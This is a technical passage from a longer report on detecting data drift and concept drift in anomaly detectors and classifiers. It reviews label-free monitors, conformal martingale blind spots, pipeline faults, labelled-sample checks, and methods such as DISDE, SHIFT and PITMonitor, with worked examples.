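Experimental results agree with the proof. Solozobov changed labels in a dataset of 1.37 million loans but left the features alone. Four monitors, which tracked features, scores, confidence and prediction entropy, all showed exactly zero change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a similar test on fraud data.

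In that 2026 paper, relabelling frauds as legitimate cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%, and the monitors detected nothing in any of five periods. This result was inevitable because the monitors don't use the labels, so it illustrates the proof without adding evidence for it.

Sanderink shows the limit of detecting drift without new labels, using a method that pools a model's estimated errors over 10,000 pictures. The method recognised harmful drift with an AUROC of 0.955 when the pictures were corrupted, but 0.500, no better than chance, when only their labels had changed.

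A change in P(X) does not show whether P(Y | X) has changed. For example, the PSI of the night logins is 0.22 whether the cause is a wave of intrusions or covariate drift from staff moving to the night shift.

### Benchmarks of drift monitors

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 monitors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, added one drift at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of drift. Most of the monitors track a classifier's errors and so need labels. The table shows one of these, SEED, and two that don't need labels, ABCD(X) and STUDD. ABCD(X) monitors the inputs. STUDD trains a second model to imitate the classifier and monitors how closely it does so. The numbers are average ranks for sudden drifts, where 1 is best and 14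 is worst.

| Drift | ABCD(X), no labels | STUDD, no labels | SEED, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features change places | 1.0 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Inputs with high values of one feature disappear | 12.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| One class becomes rarer | 13.1 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One class gets the label of another | 13.1 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

ABCD(X) was the best monitor on every dataset when features swapped places, and one of the worst when only labels changed, as the proof implies. But it did almost as badly on a change in the inputs, when half the range of a feature disappeared, so a monitor may miss a drift that it can in principle detect. SEED's results are better than most operators could expect, because the benchmark supplied every label immediately.

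Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, tested seven label-free monitors on eleven real data streams. They left out three others that were too slow or depended on chance. They recommend three of the seven, but which is best depends on the measure of success. They also found flaws in two of the measures that researchers use.

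A test can also detect drift without showing whether the drift is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 14 changes in data, seven of which lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. An MMD test flagged at least 91% of the batches in six of the seven harmful cases, but it also flagged practically every batch in five of the seven harmless ones, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

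A classifier's error rate is the share of inputs that fall in regions where it makes mistakes. Drift that only moves inputs between regions where the classifier is correct does not change this rate, but a test on the inputs still detects the drift.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor, CALD, that responds more to harmful drift. It briefly retrains the last part of the classifier to contradict its own predictions on the new inputs while staying correct on some labelled old ones. These goals conflict when the new inputs resemble the old, which keeps the error on the old inputs high. If the new inputs are unfamiliar, the model can meet both, so CALD raises an alarm when that error is unusually low.

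When the better of two versions was used for each dataset, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful cases. It raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches in four of the harmless cases, but raised one on at least 92% in two others. The researchers also used known examples of drift to choose a setting for each dataset. An operator could not do this before the drift, but the researchers report similar average results with a fixed setting. They say CALD cannot detect pure concept drift.

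### Drift that leaves the scores unchanged

Tests on scores can also miss changes in the inputs, because a score reduces many features to one number and very different inputs can have the same score. If drift changes the inputs but not the distribution of their scores, no test on those scores can detect it. The proof is the one above, with scores in place of inputs.

Hallberg Szabadváry gives an example with two measurements, u and v. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The score depends on how probable v is given u:

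f(v | u) = e^(−r²/1.5) / √(1.5π), where r = v − u/2

The score therefore depends only on r, the difference between v and the value that u predicts. Suppose the mean of u moves to 20 and the mean of v to 10. The mean of r is still 10 − 20/2 = 0, and its spread is unchanged. The old and new data form two completely separate clusters, but the scores have the same distribution, so the p-values remain evenly spread. In a simulation with 10,000 points before the change and 10,000 after it, the martingale did not detect the change. When both means moved only to 2, which shifts the mean of r to 1, the martingale's stake grew to more than 10²⁵⁵.

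In conformal prediction, v is usually the outcome that a model predicts, so this monitor needs labels. The same thing can happen without labels if v is another measurement. Suppose u is a server's workload and v is its temperature, and a detector raises an alarm when the temperature is improbable for the workload. If an intruder uses the server to mine cryptocurrency, workload and temperature may rise together in their usual relationship. The detector then misses the attack and the score test misses the drift, but a KS test on the workload alone would detect the drift at once.

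Failing to detect a change in the inputs that leaves the score distribution the same is sometimes harmless. If all the new inputs are normal, the false-positive rate stays the same too. Hallberg Szabadváry likewise notes that the model's predictions in the example remain as valid and as precise as before. The danger is that the new inputs may include anomalies that score like the old normal inputs.

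A later paper, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, measures how much of a drift a score hides. Let P be the old distribution of inputs and T the new one. Reweight the new inputs until their scores have the old distribution, and call the result Q*. Of all the distributions that the score cannot distinguish from P, this is the closest to T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which OWAD also uses, then splits into two parts:

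D(P‖T) = D(P‖Q*) + D(Q*‖T)

The last term is the divergence between the old and new score distributions, which a score test can detect. The term before it is the hidden part, which comes from differences between inputs with the same score. In the example with two measurements, the small move to (2, 2) has a total divergence of about 2.7, of which about 0.2 is detectable. The move to (20, 10) has a total divergence of 200, all of it hidden.

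The paper also demonstrates the effect on images. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence in its top answer as the score. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in a test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five with the closest scores. The martingale behaved as it had on digits, although every picture was now a letter. It quickly detected the change when the letters were chosen without regard to their scores.

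The hidden part disappears if the score is the ratio of the new density to the old one, but an operator would have to know the drift in advance to compute that ratio. It is more practical to monitor several different scores, or to test the inputs as well. In the example with two measurements, adding a score for the distance from the old mean reveals the change. An attacker who knows which scores the operator monitors may still evade detection.

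### Changed users or a broken pipeline

An alarm can be right that the inputs have changed without showing whether the world has changed or only the recorded data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) illustrates this with a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel, partly from how much each has listened recently. Recorded listening falls if people start listening less, and more of them then cancel. It also falls if a database join fails and the software fills in zeros for some users, but those users listen as much as before and are no more likely to cancel.

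A change in behaviour may require a new threshold or a new model, while a failed join needs to be repaired. The two cases also require different methods for estimating how well the model now works. Leest and colleagues compared two such methods that don't use new labels.

Importance weighting, the reweighting described earlier, assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one so that the total difference between matched records is as small as possible, then copies the old record's label. It assumes that the recorded features have changed but the true outcomes have not. The table shows the average error of each method's estimate of the F-score. For comparison, it also shows the error from assuming no change.

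| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only when its assumption fits the cause. Importance weighting assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, so it fails after the broken join. Records with zero activity used to come from people who had stopped listening, but now they often come from active listeners. P(Y | X) has therefore changed in the recorded data, as it did when the login company's join failed. When both changes happen together, each method does worse than assuming nothing has changed.

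The pipeline's own records can often show which case applies, even though the recorded features cannot. Many systems log whether each record's join succeeded, how old a stored summary was when the model used it, how far processing lagged behind events, and which version of the software computed a feature. A jump in failed joins points to a pipeline fault, whether or not user behavior has also changed.

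Leest and colleagues then recreate the fault in old records that already have labels. If the join now fails for half of the records, they blank out the same features in half of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They also reweight the old records to match current users, using only features that the fault did not affect, such as age or country. The model's performance on these altered records is an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the calculation without the fault shows how much a repair would improve performance.

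In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates. The main experiments assumed that the operator had already identified every fault, which is the hardest step if the pipeline's records are poor.

The same approach could help with an anomaly detector. After the login company's join failed, an operator could set the hour of every stored harmless login to zero and score the logins again. All would raise an alarm with the same score, so the operator would know that no threshold can help until someone repairs the join.

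Reweighting on the unaffected features still assumes that, among users who are alike in those features, neither their other behaviour nor their likelihood of cancelling has changed. If the pipeline is working and the inputs have changed anyway, the operator needs new labels to find out whether the anomaly probabilities have changed too.

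## How labelled samples show which change occurred

With labels, an operator can settle questions that unlabelled inputs leave open, but labels take staff time and, for fraud or loans, months of waiting. The operator should therefore start with the checks that need the fewest labels and stop once the remedy is clear.

### Five checks, in order

1. Rule out a data fault, using the pipeline's own records.
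2. Verify a sample of current normal inputs and count how many reach the old threshold.
3. Set a new threshold with a separate sample of verified normal inputs.
4. Count how many recent anomalies reach the new threshold. If there are too few, add test attacks.
5. Compare the ranking before and after, both overall and near the threshold. If there are enough new labels, train a second detector on some of them and compare it with the old one on the rest, at the same false-positive rate.

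Faults can affect the labels as well as the inputs. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, simulated 96,000 records of tests for diabetes in pregnancy. During the first two years, careless coding gave a positive label to many women with low blood sugar, and models trained on those years did badly on later ones. This looks like concept drift because the recorded relation between test results and diagnosis changed, but the disease stayed the same, so the right response was to fix the coding.

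The second check needs fairly few labels. If the old threshold still flags 1% of normal inputs, a sample of 1,000 of them will usually contain 4 to 17 false alarms. If drift raises the rate to 9.2%, the sample will contain about 92. The fourth check is harder because anomalies are scarce. With 50 anomalies and a true detection rate of 75%, the estimated rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A sample of 50 is therefore enough to notice a fall to 37%, but reliably detecting a fall to 65% takes about 160 anomalies.

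Test attacks are easier to obtain, but they show only how well the detector handles attacks that the testers thought of. Like the stored prompts discussed earlier, a stored set of attacks can reveal a bad model update but not a change in what real attackers do. It can also show how many more of the stored attacks the detector would miss at a higher threshold.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these checks in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, on probes for two models that handle both images and text. The probes flag requests that are unsafe given the picture, such as asking how to serve food that has visibly spoiled. The researchers trained probes on one benchmark and used them on another, in both directions and at four depths in each model, giving 16 combinations.

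With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign requests, the probes flagged between 1.7% and 79.5% of those on the new benchmark. Resetting the threshold brought every rate to between 4.2% and 5.1%, but the rates were bound to end up near the target because the same benign requests were used to set and test the threshold. Detection was poor, with rates between 6.4% and 14.4% when averaged over the four depths. Even a threshold chosen with the test labels caught no more than 14.8%. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67.

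Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The top of that range is inflated because 58.5% of the records in one benchmark share a photograph with the training data. On unseen photographs, probes trained this way caught 30% to 41%, still at least twice as many as the transferred probes.

A new score helps here and a new threshold doesn't, but the cause of the failure is less clear. The standard for which requests are unsafe had not changed, and Zhang and colleagues also found that probes could do well on both benchmarks using only the pictures. The probes may have learned patterns specific to one collection of pictures. If so, the change was covariate drift towards inputs that the score had never ranked correctly.

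### What the results suggest

| False-positive rate at the old threshold | Detection rate after recalibration | Likely cause | Remedy | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Back to its old level | Covariate drift that moved both classes alike, or an update to the model beneath the detector | New threshold | Only the cause |
| Higher | Lower, and a retrained detector does no better | Normal inputs now resemble anomalies, or borderline inputs are more common | New feature | Yes |
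| Higher | Lower, but a retrained detector does better | Inputs that the score always ranked wrongly are more common, or the order of anomaly probabilities has changed | New score | Yes |
| About the same | Lower | Anomalies have changed, more inputs now count as anomalies, or borderline inputs are more common | New score or feature | Yes |
| About the same | About the same, but precision has changed | The base rate has changed | Often none | Rarely |
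| About the same | About the same, with the same precision | No harmful drift, or new anomalies that the sample missed | Keep sampling | Yes |
| Close to 0% or 100% | Close to 0% or 100% at any threshold | Data fault | Repair the pipeline | Until the records confirm it |

The fourth row is ambiguous even with perfect measurements. In an earlier example, after covariate drift towards borderline inputs, the old threshold had a false-positive rate of 1.3% and a detection rate of 46%. If attackers had instead lowered their mean score from 3 to 2.2, the false-positive rate would have been 1% and the detection rate about 46%. Few operators could use the error rates to tell these cases apart.

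The timing of a shift can narrow down its causes. After a sudden change, such as a new records system, Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest separating the data from before and after the event and favouring the later data in training. For slow trends they suggest regular retraining, and for seasonal changes either a model that includes the season or a separate model for each season. These remedies apply to both covariate drift and concept drift, so the timing does not show which of the two has happened.

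### Comparing similar inputs before and after

The direct test for concept drift is to compare the share of confirmed anomalies among similar inputs before and after the change.

In the login example, the operator could not tell from the login times why night logins had become ten times as common, but could find out by labelling 100 of them, chosen at random. About 8 would be intrusions after covariate drift, about 1 after 90 staff moved to the night shift, and about 92 during a wave of familiar attacks. Suppose the operator concludes that the anomaly probability has fallen if the sample contains at most two intrusions. The operator would reach this conclusion wrongly about 1% of the time after covariate drift, and correctly about 95% of the time after the staff's move.

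When inputs have many features, few of them match exactly. The operator can instead fit a model of the anomaly probability to the old labels and another to the new ones. Logistic regression is a simple choice:

ln(odds that x is an anomaly) = a + c·x

This equation holds exactly in the bell-curve example, with c = 3 and a = −11.4 before any drift. With enough labels, the fitted values after each kind of drift would be as follows.

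| Drift | Intercept a | Slope c |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.4 | 3 |
| Covariate drift of any kind | −11.4 | 3 |
| Base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | −9.1 | 3 |
| Normal mean moves from 0 to 1 | −10.9 | 2 |
| Anomaly mean moves from 3 to 0.5 | −7.0 | 0.5 |
| Anomaly mean moves from 3 to −3 | −11.4 | −3 |

A change in the slope or intercept means concept drift. A change in the intercept alone points to label shift. The old ranking holds as long as the slope stays positive and reverses if the slope becomes negative.

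The test is valid only if both sets of labels follow the same definition. After a policy change, staff can relabel a sample of old inputs under the new policy. If the difference between old and new inputs then disappears, it came from the new definition rather than from a change in behaviour.

The labels being compared also need to have had the same amount of time to arrive. Suppose customers report half of all card fraud within two months and the rest later. The confirmed fraud share among payments made two months ago will then be half its final value, which can be mistaken for a sharp fall in anomaly probability. The operator can avoid this mistake by comparing these payments with older ones, counting only fraud reported within two months of each payment.

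Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend detecting concept shift by comparing what confirmed anomalies look like before and after, that is, P(X | Y) rather than P(Y | X). This helps with some changes, such as the faulty diabetes coding, but it cannot reliably replace comparing P(Y | X), because pure covariate drift can also change the appearance of both classes. In the earlier worked case, covariate drift moved the bell curves of normal inputs and anomalies up by 1 without changing the probability of an anomaly at any given input.

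### Why score bands can mislead

Inputs with similar scores can be of very different kinds, even though scores are the obvious way to group similar inputs because every detector supplies them. For example, a band of scores might contain remote logins, of which 1% are intrusions, and bulk downloads, of which 20% are.

| Situation | Remote logins | Bulk downloads | Share of anomalies in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
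| Before | 900, of which 1% are anomalies | 100, of which 20% are anomalies | 2.9% |
| Downloads become more common | 500, of which 1% are anomalies | 500, of which 20% are anomalies | 10.5% |
| Downloads become more common and less suspicious | 500, of which 1% are anomalies | 500, of which 4.8% are anomalies | 2.9% |

In the second row, the share of anomalies in the score band more than triples, although neither kind of event has become more likely to be an anomaly. Comparing score bands would wrongly suggest concept drift in the features. In the third row, the probability that a download is an anomaly falls by three-quarters, but the share of anomalies in the band does not change, so the comparison would miss real concept drift.

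If the operator knows which features matter, they can solve the problem by comparing events only within the same group, such as remote logins or downloads. Testing many groups creates the same risk of false alarms as testing many features.

The share in the whole band still helps set the threshold, because it shows what fraction of alarms at that score will be real. In the second row, a lower threshold may now be worthwhile. Retraining the detector would help more, because it could then rank downloads above remote logins.

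### How many labels it takes

At a base rate of 0.1%, labelling 50,000 random events yields about 50 anomalies. At a minute per event, that takes more than 800 hours. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% requires 160 anomalies, and finding them would mean labelling about 160,000 events.

Labelling only the alarms takes much less work, but it leaves out the anomalies that the detector misses. Every anomaly that staff find this way has raised an alarm, so the measured detection rate is 100% whatever the real rate is. A model retrained on these labels also gets no examples of the anomalies that the old model missed.

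Sampling by score band is a compromise. The operator labels a larger share of high-scoring events than of low-scoring ones, chooses at random within each band, and then corrects for the unequal sampling:

estimated anomalies = sum over bands of (events in band / labels in band) × anomalies found in band

The estimated detection rate is the number of anomalies in the alarm band divided by the total number of anomalies in all bands. The table applies this to a million events from the original bell-curve example, with 10,000 labels.

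| Score | Events | Labels | Events each label represents | Anomalies found, on average | Estimated anomalies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 or higher (alarms) | 10,740 | 2,000 | 5.4 | 140 | 750 |
| 1 to 2.326 | 148,700 | 6,000 | 25 | 9 | 227 |
| Below 1 | 840,500 | 2,000 | 420 | 0.05 | 23 |

These labels yield about 149 anomalies, compared with 10 from a random sample of the same size. However, most of those 149 are in the alarm band, and the estimate of missed anomalies is based on about nine anomalies.

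The estimate is least reliable in the lowest band. The operator will usually find no anomalies there, which gives an estimated detection rate of about 77%. If one turns up by chance, it counts as 420, and the estimate drops to 54%. Even when the operator finds none in n labels, a standard rule of thumb allows for a true share of up to about 3/n. Here that is 0.15% of the band, or about 1,260 events, more than all the anomalies in the example. A sudden low estimate is therefore a reason to label more low-scoring events before drawing a conclusion.

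Labels outside the alarm band can reveal a serious problem that labels on alarms may not identify. Suppose attackers blend in and their mean score falls from 3 to 0.5. The detector then catches 34 attacks per million events instead of 750. It would also catch 34 if attackers kept their old methods but attacked only about 45 times per million events instead of 1,000. In both cases, labelling 2,000 alarms would find about seven real attacks. Labelling 6,000 events in the middle band would find about 11 attacks if the attackers had blended in, and usually none if they were attacking less often.

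Sampling by score works best while the score still ranks anomalies near the top, but whether it still does is what the operator is trying to check. It is therefore worth labelling some random samples from the bottom too, even if most of them turn out to be normal.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

With labelled samples from before and after a decline in performance, an operator can also estimate how much each kind of drift contributed to it. Cai and colleagues' method for this is called DISDE. An operator can compare the old and new relations between inputs and labels only for inputs that occur in both periods, so DISDE constructs a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs that occur often in both.

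Let p(x) be the density of an input in the old data and q(x) its density in the new. The shared density is proportional to

p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure the detector's average error on the old labelled sample and on the new one.
2. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.
3. Weight each old input by q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) and each new input by p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). If the two samples are equally large, these weights are the classifier's probabilities that the old input is new and that the new input is old.
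4. Calculate the weighted average error for each sample. Both averages now describe the same shared mix of inputs, one under the old relation and the other under the new.
5. Subtract successive averages.

The total change in error is then the sum of three terms:

- the old relation's error on shared inputs, minus its error on old inputs
- the new relation's error on shared inputs, minus the old relation's error on them
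- the new relation's error on new inputs, minus its error on shared inputs

In order, these are the three parts described earlier: familiar but difficult inputs, a changed relation, and inputs that were rare or absent before.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on the employment model described earlier. For the move from West Virginia to Maryland, they withheld people's education from the model. In two further tests, they trained the model on data that contained only people aged 25 or under, or too many of them, and then applied it to the general population.

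| Test | Familiar but difficult inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points |

DISDE identified the right kind of change in both tests. In the first, the relation differed between states because education was missing from the features, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the second, training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

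The third result is harder to use as a guide. The largest term points to rare inputs, which would suggest collecting more data, but reweighting the old data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers concede that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

When old and new inputs barely overlap, the shared distribution is estimated from a few unusual records, and the method is invalid if there is no overlap. With partial overlap, the second term measures change only among the shared inputs. In the test with young people, those inputs include nobody over 25, so the second term's estimate of zero does not show whether the relation changed among older people. Any such change would appear in the third term.

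The result also depends on how the operator represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the features learned by two classifiers of satellite images, both trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. For the first, an ordinary classifier, nearly all of the 7.4-point drop in performance came from a change in the features. The second had been trained to make old and new features indistinguishable. Its performance dropped by 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those points came from a changed relation between features and labels. The pictures were the same in both cases, so forcing the features to look alike had turned most of the apparent covariate drift into apparent concept drift. Grouping inputs by score can also make covariate drift look like concept drift.

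For an anomaly detector, DISDE mostly measures the effect of false alarms, because anomalies are so rare. When the 90 staff moved to the night shift, the day-or-night detector's error rate rose from 0.9% to 9.9%. DISDE's formulas assign 0.8 points of this rise to the first term, 0.1 to the second and 8.1 to the third. The second term, which measures concept drift, is small even though the anomaly probability of a night login fell by 90%. The rise came almost entirely from having ten times as many night logins. Each term shows how much a change affected average error, so a small second term does not rule out concept drift. DISDE also works only for errors that are averages over inputs, which excludes the F-score.

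### Subgroups and the unexplained remainder

Average performance can also hide a large decline in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, introduced SHIFT, a set of tests for finding such groups. The operator chooses the smallest group worth considering and the largest acceptable decline. SHIFT searches part of the data for a group that covariate drift or concept drift has harmed by more than the acceptable amount, then uses the rest to test whether the harm is real, so that the search itself doesn't create a false result.

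If a test finds a harmed group, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible. It flags a variable unless the data contradict the idea that changes in it explain the harm. A small sample provides little evidence against wrong explanations, so many variables that are not responsible can remain flagged. The flags are suggestions for a person to investigate.

In a simulation with 8,000 labelled examples from each period, SHIFT detected covariate drift in 94% of trials but concept drift in a subgroup in only 56%. An MMD test detected them in 46% and 6% of trials. Concept drift would be harder to detect if anomalies were rare, because a subgroup containing 5% of 8,000 inputs has 400 members, and at a 0.1% base rate it would usually contain no anomalies.

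Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when it was used at another hospital, and by 15.4% in one group containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both covariate drift and concept drift. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this difference, the test for harmful covariate drift was no longer significant. A drift test can therefore give an operator reason to repeat the first check, for data faults.

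In another study, the researchers moved a model that predicts public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT flagged demographic variables and a group containing about half of the new data. Updating the model only for that group and those variables raised AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining it for everyone raised AUROC to 0.730. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage over full retraining is uncertain.

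Credit-risk staff often need a more routine procedure because a decline in a model can trigger a formal review. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes one based on the KS statistic, applied here to the scores of good and bad borrowers. It equals the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate at any threshold, so it measures ranking. The procedure has four steps:

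1. Resample the data to find out whether the decline is larger than chance and larger than the lender's limit, which is 20% in the examples.
2. Remove products that exist in only one period, and reweight the old data to match the current mix of the others.
3. Reweight the old data again so that the borrowers' features match current ones.
4. Treat any large decline that remains as deterioration of the model, consistent with concept drift.

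Wang simulated the third step twice. In the first simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave a KS of 20.7%, so the new mix of borrowers explained the decline. In the second, the features stayed the same but the scores separated good from bad borrowers less well, and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave a KS of 75.4%, so the mix of borrowers did not explain the decline, and the procedure correctly moved on to the fourth step.

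These simulations show that the steps can work when there is one known cause, but not that whatever remains in real data is concept drift. Because of the limits of reweighting described earlier, if a lender starts approving a new kind of borrower within an existing product, any decline in how well the model ranks those borrowers counts toward the remainder. Most of this decline would fall in DISDE's third term. The remainder can also include data faults, immature labels and random error. Wang resamples the data in the first step but gives no margin of error for the remainder.

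One of the simulations gives a reason to be cautious about the weights. The features had the same distribution in both periods, so a classifier should have been unable to tell old borrowers from new, with an AUROC near 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.644, which Wang describes as close to uninformative, but an operator could mistake a value that high for a sign of covariate drift. One possible explanation is that the classifier was tested on its own training data.

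A small remainder doesn't rule out concept drift either. A rise in the base rate changes anomaly probabilities but not KS, and opposite changes in two groups can cancel out. Wang lists an overly simple model, as well as a changed relation, among the possible causes of the remainder. The fourth step is therefore a reasonable basis for investigating further, but comparing similar inputs directly is the better test of concept drift. SHIFT tests for concept drift separately instead of treating it as a remainder. But that test also has to estimate how the old relation would have applied to new inputs, so it too becomes guesswork for inputs unlike any in the old data.

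### Monitoring with few or delayed labels

A one-off audit is suitable when an operator already suspects drift. To catch later drift, the operator can keep labelling a few inputs, but each daily check of the results adds another chance of a false alarm. Two methods published in 2026 limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses. A second model guesses the label of every input, and the true labels show how far the guesses are off on average:

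estimated error = η × (average guessed error on unlabelled inputs) + average of (true error − η × guessed error) on labelled inputs

Here η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. If η is 1, the guesses imply an error rate of 6%, and the true error on labelled inputs averages 3 points higher than the guessed error, then the estimate is 9%. This method is correct on average even if the second model guesses badly, but good guesses make the estimate more precise.

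The monitor averages all of these estimates since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit for this average exceeds an upper confidence limit for the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the original error rate by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a preset maximum. Zhang and colleagues usually set this maximum at 25%, which is high for a system where each alarm may lead to expensive retraining.

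The monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. On images that gradually became noisier, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled inputs. On questions for a language model, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. Using a second model's guesses about the unlabelled inputs therefore shortened the delay by 12% to 20%. Better guesses shortened it more. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with 509 for a small open model.

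Averaging over all past steps makes the monitor slow to detect a rise in errors after a long period with few of them. Suppose the error rate is 2% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 12%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average since deployment takes another 10,000 steps to reach 7%, so the monitor would not raise an alarm before then.

Overall error is also a poor measure for rare anomalies. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that went from missing a quarter of anomalies to missing all of them would raise its error rate by only 0.075 percentage points. An operator who labels one random sample per step would see an anomaly only about once in 1,000 steps. The method works better for monitoring false alarms. To monitor missed anomalies, the operator needs a separate stream of confirmed anomalies.

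*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which checks whether the relationship between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes stays the same. For each input, it records the probability the model assigned to values at or below the actual outcome. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the predictions are wrong in a consistent way, the numbers follow some other stable pattern. PITMonitor bets against the pattern staying stable, much like the conformal test martingale described earlier.

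A change could begin at any time, so the test divides its stake among all possible starting times, giving time t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). The 5% limit on false alarms still holds if the alarm is set at a total stake of 20. Later starting times get smaller shares, so later changes need stronger evidence. A bet that starts at input 2,501 has to grow by a factor of about 125 million to trigger an alarm by itself.

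Farran ran 10,000 trials on artificial data, each with 2,500 outcomes before a drift and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of trials and detected the drift in the other 96.2%.

| Drift | Average delay, PITMonitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
| Spreading from a small part of the inputs | 1,919 outcomes | 115 outcomes |

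ADWIN, an established monitor that adjusts how much past data it uses, was faster in every case and had false alarms in 0.9% of trials. But ADWIN does not limit the chance of a false alarm when it runs indefinitely, so its advantage in a test of this length may not last through years of use.

PITMonitor needs the true outcome of every input, and it needs predicted probabilities, which many anomaly detectors do not supply. It also raises an alarm if the predictions improve. An alarm points to concept drift only if the probabilities were right for every kind of input before the change. Suppose a model overestimates the risk of night logins and underestimates the risk of day logins. Covariate drift towards night logins then changes how well the predictions match the outcomes overall, even though the true probability of an anomaly has not changed for either kind of login.

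Neither method removes the wait for labels. If an investigation takes 90 days, even a monitor that reacts instantly to outcomes is 90 days late. Using each label as soon as it arrives can also mislead, because the first labels may come mainly from obvious frauds. Waiting until every input has reached the same age avoids that bias but lengthens the delay. In the meantime, the operator can track the false-positive rate, since staff can often verify a sample of normal inputs within days.
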